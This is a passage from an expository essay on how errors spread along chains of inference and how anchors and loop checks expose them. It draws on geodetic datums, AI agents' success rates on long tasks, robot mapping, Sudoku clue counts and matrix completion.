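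The 1983 datum was also anchored in a new way, by satellite positioning at 612 stations in Alaska and the 48 contiguous states. Receivers at these stations had recorded radio signals from passing satellites. The change in a signal's frequency as a satellite passes, combined with the satellite's known orbit, gives the receiver's position relative to the Earth as a whole. Radio telescopes added 112 measurements of the lines between distant sites, from differences in the arrival times of signals from space. In an early test of the satellite receivers, their positions had differed from the 1927 coordinates by almost 10 m, and other evidence supported the satellite positions.

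These anchors did two things that more triangulation could not. They connected Hawaii, Greenland and the Caribbean islands to the continental solution, which no ground measurements had done. They also stopped errors from building up with distance, because a remote station now had an anchor in its own region.

The adjustment gave the satellite positions standard deviations of about half a metre and weighted them against all the other data, rather than holding them fixed, so a conflict could cast doubt on either. At Chilligan, a station in Alaska, the difference between the satellite position and the adjusted one was in the opposite direction from the differences at neighbouring stations. A blunder in the satellite observation was possible, but the National Geodetic Survey thought the more likely cause was an error in its model of ground movement in the 1964 earthquake, which it had used to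 correct older measurements.

More than 30 surveys with the Global Positioning System (GPS) soon provided an independent test of the adjustment, which had used only one of them. For the best class of station, the typical error in the distance between two points K kilometres apart was about 0.008 × K^0.7 metres, or 4 cm at 10 km and 20 cm at 100 km. A 1950 formula for the old network, converted to the same basis, gives 64 cm at 100 km.

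The residuals, however, were larger than expected. If the assumed standard deviations had been right, the overall ratio of actual to expected residuals would have been between 0.99 and 1.01. It was 2.18 in the first solution and 1.35 in the last, after staff had corrected many blunders. The remaining excess came partly from overconfidence in some coastal surveys and in measurements along steep lines, and partly from errors in the models of ground movement. The residuals alone could not show how much these problems affected the positions, but the GPS comparison suggests that the effect on most of them was small.

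The anchors also shared an error. The 1983 datum places its origin about 2.24 m from the Earth's true centre of mass, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *NSRS2022* (2026). This is the same kind of error as the wrong height for A, but on a continental scale. It hardly affects distances between stations, and no ground survey could have detected it, but it matters to anyone who combines the old coordinates with modern satellite positions.

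An accurately measured anchor can also become wrong later, because continents drift and land subsides. The United States is therefore replacing the 1983 datum with four reference frames, one for each of the North American, Pacific, Caribbean and Mariana tectonic plates (Geo Week News, 2025). Every coordinate will carry the date to which it applies. The current height system, from 1988, will be replaced by one based on satellite positioning and a model of the Earth's gravity (xyHt, *Brave New Coordinates*, 2026).

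The National Geodetic Survey began planning the change in 2007 and first aimed to finish in 2018, then in 2022. It released its main tools for public testing on September 15, 2026, and will stop accepting new survey data on January 13, 2027, according to NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System* (2026). Official adoption should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames*. The primary anchors will then be satellites and permanent receivers that continuously record their signals. The old marks in the ground will remain useful only if somebody measures them again.

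## Errors along chains of inference and the loops that reveal them

Most errors in a levelling network are a few millimetres, so even a long route gives a useful height. A logical relation, by contrast, is usually either right or wrong, and a single wrong one can reverse every conclusion that depends on it. How far a verified fact can be carried depends on how often the relations are wrong, whether their errors can cancel, and whether any check reveals them.

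### Two kinds of chain

In some chains of inference, every step has to be right. A proof, for example, fails if one line is invalid. If each of k steps is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability (1 − ε)^k.

A chain of "same" and "opposite" relations tolerates errors better, because a second wrong relation undoes the first. The value at the end is right whenever the number of errors is even. If each relation scores +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, the product of the scores is +1 when the end value is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average score of one relation is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, and because the errors are independent, the average of the product is (1 − 2ε)^k. That average equals the probability of a right end value minus the probability of a wrong one, so the end value is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^k)/2.

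| Steps, each wrong 5% of the time | Every step must be right | Errors can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

After 50 relations, the anchor fact gives almost no information about the last claim, so the value inferred for that claim is right only about half the time. The difference between 0.60 and 0.67 is the chance that a ten-step chain contains errors that cancel, which makes the last claim right but leaves some earlier claims wrong.

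Both formulas depend heavily on errors at different steps being independent. Suppose a common cause makes all ten steps wrong together 5% of the time, and otherwise all ten are right. Each step still has an error rate of 5%, but the probability that all ten are right is now 0.95. The end value of a same-or-opposite chain is always right, because when all ten steps are wrong, the ten reversals cancel. With eleven steps, it would be right 95% of the time.

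### Language models on long tasks

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the first kind of chain to AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had tested agents on 170 tasks, largely in software, and compared their success rates with the time people needed. Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

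The model predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model fits human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

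Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall, had given a falling rate for every model. However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps in half of the tasks and at 20% of steps in the other half. The rate within each task stays constant, but the overall rate falls from 10.5% at the first step to 1.3% at the twenty-first, because by then nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks.

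In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's type of curve cannot separate these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, doubling the length adds less risk than a second run, so two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task more than twice as long. None of Zhao's main estimates gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, runs from different batches pointed to a rising one. The newer data were less clear, and the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a real rise could mean either that errors compound or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. The method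 also assumes that repeated runs are independent.

Controlled experiments can test the effect of earlier errors more directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth word without an error.

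Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether a model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, did worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not be true of all reasoning models, because *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong earlier turns also led Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, to make mistakes.

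Under this *self-conditioning*, (1 − ε)^k still gives the chance of a perfect run if ε is the error rate after an error-free history, because a perfect run never contains an earlier error. Using the average error rate instead underestimates that chance. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 10% afterwards. It completes 100 steps perfectly 37% of the time. Its average error rate across all runs of that length is 4.3%, which would give only about 1% in the formula.

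Errors can affect later answers even when the answers are logically independent. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, asked models to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, a task in which no answer depends on an earlier one. They edited some of the earlier letters in a model's output and had the model regenerate the next one. Introducing errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. The share of errors in the whole output had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell as outputs grew longer, but 95% of that loss had occurred by about the 67th letter.

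Models can also recover from an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the written reasoning and made the models continue from there. The models reached a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected the step in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without correcting it in 45.3%. A formula that treats every wrong step as fatal would have greatly overestimated how often they failed.

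Other errors persist until something outside the chain corrects them. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, number a long series of records. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. Each later step correctly added 1, so the error carried forward unchanged, as an error in a benchmark height does. In another 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, and all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps.

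### Checking a loop

If another relation joins the two ends of a chain, the chain becomes a loop, and following the relations around it must lead back to the starting value. This requirement is called *cycle closure*. For same-or-opposite relations, the number of "opposite" relations around the loop must be even. Surveyors apply the same test to height differences when they calculate a loop's misclosure.

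Suppose three claims form a triangle, and each relation is wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others.

| Wrong relations | Probability | Does the loop close? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | Yes |
| One | 0.135 | No |
| Two | 0.007 | Yes |
| Three | 0.0001 | No |

The check detects one or three errors, which together have a probability of 0.136, but misses two. If the triangle closes, the probability that a given relation is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If it does not close, that probability rises to about one third, so finding the error requires evidence from outside the triangle.

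Short loops are more informative than long ones. A loop of ten relations closes 67% of the time, and about 11% of the loops that close contain errors, compared with 0.8% of triangles that close. Long loops are also less informative for software that builds three-dimensional models from photographs. This software can mistake one of a building's identical windows for another and so align two photographs wrongly. To find such mistakes, researchers chain the estimated transformations between photographs around many overlapping loops, then infer which wrong alignments best explain the loops that fail. In long loops, small errors in correct alignments can add up and look like a mistake.

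### Errors that no loop can reveal

Some combinations of errors pass every possible loop check. This happens when the claims are divided into any two groups and every relation between the groups is reversed. These relations form a *cut*. A loop must cross between the groups an even number of times to return to its starting claim, so it contains an even number of reversed relations. The reversals cancel, and the loop still closes if it closed before.

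Conversely, if a set of errors passes every loop check in a connected network, the claims can be split into two groups, depending on whether a path to each from one chosen claim contains an even or odd number of errors. The choice of path makes no difference, because two paths with different parities would together form a loop that fails. The wrong relations are then the ones that join the two groups. The errors that loops cannot reveal are therefore exactly the reversals of whole cuts.

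In the triangle, two wrong relations always meet at one claim and cut it off from the other two. In a chain with no loops, each relation is a cut by itself, so a single error there can go unnoticed. If six claims are all related to one another, the smallest cut contains five relations. At an error rate of 5%, independent errors in all five would be extremely unlikely, but one misunderstanding could cause them all. If somebody reads a claim as meaning its opposite and then works out its relations to the other five, all five relations will be wrong and every loop will still close. Anchor facts on both sides of the cut would expose the problem.

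Calculations of how strongly drugs bind to proteins are a real example. Simulations can gradually turn one compound into another and estimate the difference in their binding free energy. A difference of 1 kcal/mol corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in binding strength. Free energy depends only on the compound and its surroundings, so the differences around a loop of compounds must add up to zero. As *One Blob to Rule Them All* points out, researchers can check this without experimental data. *Effect of set up protocols on the accuracy of alchemical free energy* used this check to look for compounds that had been placed wrongly in the protein ACK1. For one loop of three compounds, the sum was off by 1.9 kcal/mol with one way of preparing the simulations and by 0.3 with another.

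*The performance of ensemble-based free energy protocols in computing binding affinities* compares simulations with experiments for the protein ROS1. The researchers could calculate the change in binding from compound L30 to 17 others either directly or through compound L2. The direct route overestimated the change by an average of 0.99 kcal/mol, and the route through L2 by 1.17. The loops formed by the two routes therefore missed zero by an average of only about 0.2, although both routes were wrong by about 1. The steps from L2 to the other compounds agreed well with experiment, so the errors lay in the steps connecting L30 to the rest. The probable cause was that every step away from L30 added the same kind of chemical group.

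Researchers can correct a set of binding differences by spreading each loop's misclosure over the differences in it, as least squares does in levelling. This makes the differences consistent, but in the ROS1 case it would leave almost all of the error. In *Relative Binding Free Energy Estimation of Congeneric Ligands and Macromolecular Mutants*, the loops closed well, with average misclosures of 0.52 kcal/mol for loops of three and 0.23 for loops of four, but the simulations still ranked two mutant peptides in the wrong order.

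### False loops in robot maps

A robot that maps an unfamiliar building estimates its position by adding up its measured movements, so its errors accumulate. When it recognises a place it has visited, it can add a *loop closure*, a relation between its present position and the earlier one. Mapping software then adjusts the whole route, usually by least squares, much as surveyors adjust a network.

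A false loop closure, in which the software wrongly recognizes a place, can do far more damage than the drift it was meant to correct. Suppose a robot travels 100 m along a straight corridor in ten steps of 10 m, and the software mistakes the far end for the starting point. If the software gives the ten steps and the false closure equal weight, least squares shrinks each step to 0.91 m and puts the two ends of the corridor 9.1 m apart. When several robots share a map, one such error can corrupt the positions of all of them, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which describes a system for mapping with robot teams.

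One defence is to test each closure before using it. The movements around a correct loop should bring the robot back to its starting position and orientation, apart from small measurement errors. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) describes software that rejects closures whose loops have large errors and compares each new closure with earlier ones.

Another defence is to limit the penalty for ignoring a closure. In *truncated least squares*, the penalty grows with the square of the residual up to a fixed maximum. If the standard deviation of each relation in the corridor is 1 m, accepting the false closure gives a total penalty of about 909, nearly all of it from the ten shortened steps. With a maximum penalty of 9, keeping the steps and ignoring the closure gives a much lower total. However, truncation makes the best map harder to find, because a search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours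 but not the best overall.

Both defences work less well when false closures agree with one another. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, explain that places that look alike often produce many such closures. If a robot moves along a corridor that looks just like an earlier one, its software may match ten points in the second corridor to the corresponding points in the first. A loop that uses two of these false matches will close. Only a loop that includes the robot's movement from one corridor to the other can show that they are different places, and drift may have made the estimate of that movement uncertain.

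Lajoie and colleagues added a penalty for accepting one closure while rejecting another that probably shares its cause. Their method was slow, but it does not need an initial estimate of the route, and it produced correct maps even when half of the closures were highly correlated errors. According to *TACO* (2026), most mapping systems take the simpler precaution of accepting only closures that pass a strict threshold. This also rejects some genuine closures, which leaves more drift uncorrected.

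### How many noisy relations are enough

When errors are independent, more relations can compensate for them. In the random networks that Abbe and colleagues studied, an average of about seven relations per claim is enough to connect 1,000 claims if every relation is correct. If some are wrong, recovering every value takes more than connecting the claims. A claim with more wrong relations than right ones fits the network better with its value reversed, so the best-fitting assignment gets that claim wrong. The network therefore needs enough relations to make it unlikely that any claim has more wrong ones than right ones.

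Suppose the average claim has a × log n relations, where n is the number of claims. The probability that wrong relations outnumber right ones at a given claim is then roughly n raised to the power −a(√(1 − ε) − √ε)². With n claims at risk, the expected number of such claims shrinks towards zero as n grows if

a > 1/(√(1 − ε) − √ε)².

*Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming* (2015) proves that a sharp threshold exists for every error rate ε. Abbe and colleagues had earlier found the simpler value 2/(1 − 2ε)², which is accurate when ε is close to one half. For that range, they also gave a polynomial-time method that needed at most about twice the minimum number of relations.

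Doing better than chance takes far fewer relations. *An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (2018) shows that it is impossible when claims have an average of 1/(1 − 2ε)² relations or fewer, and other work shows that it is possible above that threshold, which does not depend on the number of claims. The formulas are exact only for very large networks, but they give a rough guide for 1,000 claims.

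| Share of relations that are wrong | Relations per claim to beat chance | Relations per claim to get every value right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 12 |
| 30% | 6 | 83 |
| 40% | 25 | 342 |

Even above the higher threshold, the network still needs an anchor fact to rule out the reversed assignment.

Missing relations do much less harm than wrong ones. Abbe and colleagues note that if a share ε of the relations were missing, the threshold would rise only by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). For 1,000 claims, losing 5% of the relations would raise the requirement from 6.9 per claim to 7.3, whereas getting 5% wrong would raise it to about 12. Someone who can tell which relations are unreliable therefore does better to leave them out than to guess.

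## How many known entries fix a Sudoku grid or a matrix

In a network of "same" and "opposite" relations, one anchor fact settles a whole connected component. Sudoku's rules are much weaker. One known digit rules out that digit in 20 other cells but doesn't determine what goes in any of them. The number of anchor facts a problem needs depends partly on how many consistent solutions there are and partly on who chooses the facts to check.

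### The counting bound

A set of m yes-or-no checks has at most 2ᵐ combinations of results. To separate N world-views, the checks must give each one a different combination, so 2ᵐ must be at least N, and m must be at least log₂ N. Networks of "same" and "opposite" relations need no more than this, because each check there either adds nothing new or halves the number of remaining world-views.

There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids, so a fixed list of yes-or-no questions must contain at least 73 to identify any grid. Reading a cell gives more information because it has nine possible results, but a fixed list of cells must still contain at least 23.

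The number of checks needed can be far above the bound. Suppose that at most one of 100 claims is false. There are 101 possible world-views, so the bound is seven checks. But even after 99 claims have been checked and found true, the last could still be false, so confirming that all 100 are true takes 100 checks.

In other problems, the answer depends on how the checks are chosen. Suppose a ledger has 127 pages in date order, and an archivist wants to find where the twentieth century begins. The break could be in any of 128 positions, including before the first page and after the last, so the bound is again seven. The table assumes the break falls between two pages.

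| How the archivist chooses pages | Pages to check |
|---|---|
| Already knows the answer and wants to prove it | 2 |
| Chooses each page after seeing the previous result | 7 |
| Picks pages at random | 85 on average |
| Uses a fixed list that works for every possible break | 127 |

The two pages on either side of the break prove where it is. An archivist who doesn't know where it is can start with page 64 and keep halving the range. A list of pages chosen in advance has to include every page, because without page 50, for example, it could not distinguish a break just before that page from one just after it. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the same strategies for finding a threshold on a line. The remaining error is about 1/n after n random checks, and about 1/2ⁿ if each check is chosen using the earlier results. A teacher who knows the threshold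 needs only two examples.

The counting bound applies even when the checks are chosen one after another, because seven results still have only 128 combinations. Someone who already knows the answer is not limited by it, because they can use a different pair of pages for each break.

### Teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies this last case. For each world-view, it counts the facts a helpful teacher must reveal before no other world-view fits. The *teaching dimension* is the largest of these counts. It is 2 for the ledger and 100 for the claims of which at most one is false. The facts must lead every learner who accepts them to the same answer. This rules out private codes, such as agreeing beforehand that a check of page 37 means the break is at page 90.

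A single world-view can be the only reason the teaching dimension is high. If exactly one of the 100 claims is false, "all true" is ruled out and the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1, because the teacher only has to reveal the false claim. Someone who doesn't know which claim is false may still need 99 checks. Goldman and Kearns show that, in the worst case, identifying a world-view without knowing the answer takes at least as many checks as the teaching dimension, and it can take many more, as it does here.

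A second measure, the *extended teaching dimension*, which Hegedüs introduced in 1995, comes closer to what such a checker needs. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains that it counts the checks needed to leave at most one possible world-view, even when the results match none. If every check of the 100 claims came back "true", the results would match no world-view, and 99 of those checks would be needed to leave a single candidate, so the extended teaching dimension is 99.

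Each fact rules out some rival world-views, and the teacher wants the shortest list of facts that rules out all of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding this list is equivalent to the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A teacher who always picks the fact that rules out the most remaining rivals gets a list longer than the shortest by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Why 16 Sudoku clues are never enough

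Someone who sets a Sudoku knows the solution and can choose which cells to print, so 17 printed digits, or *clues*, can fix a grid. A list of cells chosen without knowing the solution would need at least 23. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) proved by computer in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* that no puzzle with 16 clues has a unique solution.

Their proof relies on *unavoidable sets*, which are groups of cells whose digits can be rearranged to give another valid grid. One of their examples has the following digits where two rows cross two columns.

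| | Column 1 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 9 |

Exchanging the 5s and 9s in these four cells leaves the same digits in every row, column and block. A puzzle with only the other 77 digits as clues would therefore have two solutions, so a unique solution requires a clue in at least one of the four cells. Every other unavoidable set also needs at least one clue. Conversely, if a puzzle has two solutions, the cells where they differ form an unavoidable set without a clue. A set of clues therefore fixes the grid exactly when it includes a cell from every unavoidable set.

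An unavoidable set has at least two cells in every row and column it touches, so it has at least four cells. Any 78 correct digits therefore fix a grid, wherever they are. Between 17 and 77, whether the digits fix the grid depends on their positions. If 25 clues, a typical number in a newspaper, were placed at random, they would have a 22% chance of missing all four cells mentioned above. A typical grid has about 360 unavoidable sets of up to 12 cells, and the clues must include at least one cell from each.

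The four cells also show how an error can spread. Suppose a solver knows the other 77 digits, looks up the cell in row 1, column 1, and misreads the 9 as a 5. All four cells will then be wrong, but the grid will still obey every rule. Looking up a second of the four cells would expose the mistake, but rechecking the 77 known digits would not.

### The search

McGuire and colleagues had to examine only 5,472,730,538 of the 6.67 × 10²¹ grids. Changes such as relabelling the digits, turning a grid on its side or exchanging two rows within the same band of three do not affect how many clues a grid needs, so one grid can represent all those related to it by such changes. Each still has about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ possible choices of 16 cells, too many to test one by one.

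The program therefore listed the unavoidable sets of up to 12 cells in each grid and looked for *hitting sets*, here meaning choices of 16 cells that include at least one from every listed set. It added one cell at a time and abandoned a choice as soon as it could not succeed. For example, if three unavoidable sets shared no cells and none yet contained a clue, two more clues could not hit all three. When the program found a hitting set, it still had to check the puzzle with a Sudoku solver, because the 16 clues might have missed a larger, unlisted unavoidable set.

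The search took most of 2011 and used about 7.1 million core hours, or some 800 years on one processor core. By one estimate, the group's 2006 program would have needed over 300,000 processor-years. Without a computer, mathematicians had proved only that seven clues are too few. Seven clues leave out at least two digits, and swapping those digits in any solution gives a second one. In 2013, McGuire and colleagues noted that nobody had found such a proof even for eight clues.

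A search could find nothing because the program is faulty. To test their program, McGuire and colleagues changed it to look for 17-clue puzzles and ran it on every grid known to contain one. It found all the known puzzles. They also searched a random sample of one in every 5,000 grids and found nine with a 17-clue puzzle, close to the 9.3 expected if the existing list of such grids was nearly complete.

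That list contained 46,294 grids, or about one in 118,000, so 17 clues are enough only for unusually easy grids. In *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, Eppstein (2026) constructs many grids that need at least 18. The teaching dimension of Sudoku, which depends on the hardest grid, is therefore at least 18. The gap between the easiest and hardest grids can be wider in larger puzzles. Eppstein also constructs a 16 × 16 grid that needs 80 clues, although mathematicians conjecture that the easiest grids of that size need only 56.

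*Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes a *minimum-clue* puzzle, which has the fewest clues possible, from a *minimal* one, which loses its unique solution if any clue is removed. A setter who deletes unnecessary clues until no more can be removed will have a minimal puzzle, but deleting different clues might have left fewer.

### Latin squares

A *Latin square* is a grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column, like a Sudoku without blocks. Mathematicians can prove, for every size, how many known entries the easiest Latin squares need to fix the rest. *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares* (Hatami and Qian, 2016) gives this 4 × 4 example with four known entries.

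| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | | | |
| Row 2 | | 2 | | |
| Row 3 | | | | |
| Row 4 | | 4 | 2 | |

The first cell in row 4 must be 3, because its row already contains 4 and 2 and its column contains 1. The last cell in that row is then 1, and the second cell in row 1 must be 3. The same reasoning fills the rest of the square. This method is a simple form of constraint propagation. In 1999, Bate and van Rees proved that it needs at least n²/4 starting entries, rounded down, to complete an n × n square.

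For decades, mathematicians could not rule out that fewer entries might fix a square if the solver used more powerful reasoning. Hatami and Qian proved only that large squares need at least n²/10,000 entries. Bean (2026), in *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square*, proved that the exact minimum is n²/4, rounded down. With substantial help from AI, Bean showed that any partly filled square with fewer entries has an even number of completions, so it cannot have exactly one.

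Hatami and Qian cite a proof that the hardest n × n Latin squares need at least about n² − e·n^(5/3) known entries to fix them, where e is about 2.718. As n grows, the share of entries these squares need approaches 100%, while the easiest squares still need only a quarter.

### Completing a matrix

*Matrix completion* means filling in a table of numbers from a few known entries. This is impossible unless the entries are related, and the usual assumption is that the table has low *rank*. A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row. It has rank r if r rows, but no fewer, are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding.

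Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is 2 and 4, and its second row begins with 3. The second row is 1.5 times the first, so the missing entry is 6. If somebody misreads the 2 as 2.2, the same calculation gives 4 × 3/2.2, or about 5.45. Overstating the known entry by 10% therefore lowers the inferred one by about 9%. If the first entry were 0.2, the missing entry would be 60, and misreading 0.2 as 0.4, an error of the same absolute size, would halve the result to 30.

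*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives film ratings as an application. Each row is a viewer, each column is a film, and most entries are missing. If a few factors account for most of people's tastes, the full table should have approximately low rank.

An n × n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) degrees of freedom, or values that can be chosen independently before the rest are determined. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, this is 19,900 of the 1,000,000 entries, or about 2%. That many entries can be enough if they are well placed. For example, the first ten rows and first ten columns together contain 10,000 + 10,000 − 100 = 19,900 entries. If the 10 × 10 corner where they overlap has rank ten, each remaining row is a linear combination of the first ten rows, and its first ten entries determine which one. With fewer than r(2n − r) entries, infinitely many matrices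 of rank r or less can fit.

A rank-one matrix without zeros can be treated like the networks in earlier sections, with each row and column as a point and each known entry as a link between its row and its column. The known entries determine the whole matrix if and only if these links connect all the points. This takes at least 2n − 1 entries, which agrees with the formula for r = 1. When all four entries of a 2 × 2 block are known, they form a loop, and the products of the two diagonals should be equal, as in 2 × 6 = 4 × 3.

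### Random entries

In many applications nobody can choose which entries to see, so the main theorems assume that the known entries are a uniformly random sample. Even a rank-one matrix then needs many more than 2n − 1 entries, because a row or column with no known entries cannot be recovered. For n = 1,000, the minimum is 1,999 well-placed entries, but a random sample of 7,600 would still miss about one row or column on average.

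Some matrices are almost impossible to recover from a random sample of their entries. Suppose the top-right entry is 1 and every other entry is 0. This matrix has rank one, but as Candès and Recht point out, somebody who sees a random 90% of the entries will see only zeros 10% of the time, and so couldn't tell it from a matrix that is entirely zero. Even if the sample includes the 1, any unseen entry in the same row could have any value without raising the rank. Like the one false claim among 100, the 1 is an exception that can't be inferred from the other facts.

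Candès and Recht exclude such matrices with a condition called low *coherence*. For a rank-one matrix whose rows are multiples x₁ to xₙ of a common row, the coherence of the column pattern is n times the largest xᵢ², divided by the sum of all the squares. It is 1 if all the multiples have the same size and n if only one of them is not zero. For rank r, with U as the space that the columns span, the definition is

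μ(U) = (n/r) × maxᵢ ‖P_U eᵢ‖²,

where eᵢ is the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and P_U projects it onto U. Both the columns and the rows must have low coherence.

Searching directly for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries is NP-hard. Candès and Recht instead minimise the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's *singular values*. These measure the strength of the matrix's independent patterns, and a matrix of rank r has exactly r nonzero ones. Minimising their sum is a *convex* problem, so any solution better than its neighbours is also the best overall, and standard methods can solve it efficiently.

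Minimizing the nuclear norm instead of the rank does not always find the lowest-rank matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, filling the gap with 6 gives a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of about 8.1, but filling it with 2 gives a rank-two matrix with a norm of exactly 7, the lowest possible. The method therefore returns the rank-two matrix.

Candès and Recht prove that, with enough random entries, such failures become very unlikely. If the coherence is bounded and the rank is at most about n^(1/5), minimising the nuclear norm recovers every entry exactly, with high probability, from

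m ≥ C n^(6/5) r log n

known entries, where C is a constant. For matrices whose patterns point in random directions, they prove a similar result for any rank, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 6/5.

Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, reduce the power of n to 1. They need a stricter condition, *strong incoherence*, with a parameter μ. It also limits how strongly the patterns can link any two rows or columns, and how large any entry can be after every non-zero singular value is set to 1. Recovery then succeeds with probability at least 1 − n⁻³ if

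m ≥ C μ² n r (log n)⁶.

If the rank stays fixed as n grows, C μ⁴ n (log n)² entries are enough.

Candès and Tao also prove a lower limit on the number of known entries that any method needs, even with unlimited computing time. Their argument uses matrices such as a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ten 100 × 100 blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each block has rank one, with entries of equal size. The coherence is 1, the lowest possible, but only entries inside a block give information about that block's rows. In a random sample of 19,900 entries, each row has an average of two known entries inside its block, but about 134 of the 1,000 rows have none.

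The table compares these requirements for n = 1,000 and r = 10. It sets C and μ to 1 because the theorems do not give a value for C.

| Requirement | Known entries |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 19,900 |
| Lower limit for any method, if the chance of ambiguity must stay below 10% | about 82,000 |
| Candès and Recht, with exponent 5/4 | about 388,000 |
| Candès and Tao, with (log n)⁶ | about 1.1 billion |

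The last number is more than 1,000 times the number of entries in the matrix. At this rank, the formula would give a number smaller than the matrix's total only if n were above about 700 million. The theorem is important because it shows that the number of entries required grows almost as slowly as the lower limit, but it doesn't tell us how many entries a matrix of ordinary size needs.

### Wrong entries

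These theorems assume that the known entries are exact. The nuclear-norm method treats each known entry as a hard constraint, so it keeps any errors and uses them to infer other entries.

How far an error spreads depends on its position. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has rank one and only its first row and first column are known. Every other entry is the first entry in its row times the first entry in its column, divided by the top-left corner. If the corner is recorded as 10% too high, all 998,001 inferred entries will be about 9% too low. The same error elsewhere in the first row affects only the 999 inferred entries in its column. In both cases the completed matrix still has rank one, so checking the rank won't reveal the error.

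Extra known entries reduce the effect of small random errors. Taking logarithms of a positive rank-one matrix turns multiplication into addition, so we can use least squares, as surveyors do for levelling networks. If each of the three known entries in a 2 × 2 matrix has an independent error of about 10%, the inferred fourth entry will have an error of about 17%. In a 10 × 10 matrix with 99 known entries of the same quality, this method can infer the last entry to within about 5%, which is more accurate than measuring it directly.

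As in levelling, extra measurements also make a single large error easier to find. In a fully known 10 × 10 matrix, one wrong entry can be identified because the diagonal products are unequal in all 81 of the 2 × 2 blocks that contain it and in no others. But if a faulty instrument makes every known entry in one column 10% too high, the diagonal products are still equal in every block, and every inferred entry in the column is also 10% too high.

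### When the rank is wrong

Assuming too low a rank can produce a single but wrong answer. If the fourth entry of the 2 × 2 matrix is really 7, the rank is two, but the three known entries are not enough to reveal this, and the calculation still returns 6. Allowing a rank of two would avoid this error, but any number would then fit. In larger matrices too, allowing too high a rank can leave many possible answers.

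Extra entries can show that an assumed rank is too low. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 20 has 39,600 degrees of freedom. Someone who knows 30,000 well-spread entries and assumes a rank of 10 has about 10,000 more entries than that rank requires, and will usually find that no rank-10 matrix fits them. However, 30,000 entries are too few to recover the matrix at its true rank.

Even a good fit is weak evidence about isolated exceptions. If one entry of a low-rank matrix is changed, a sample that omits that entry will still fit the original matrix perfectly. If the sample includes it, the misfit alone is not enough to tell whether the entry is a mistake or a genuine exception.

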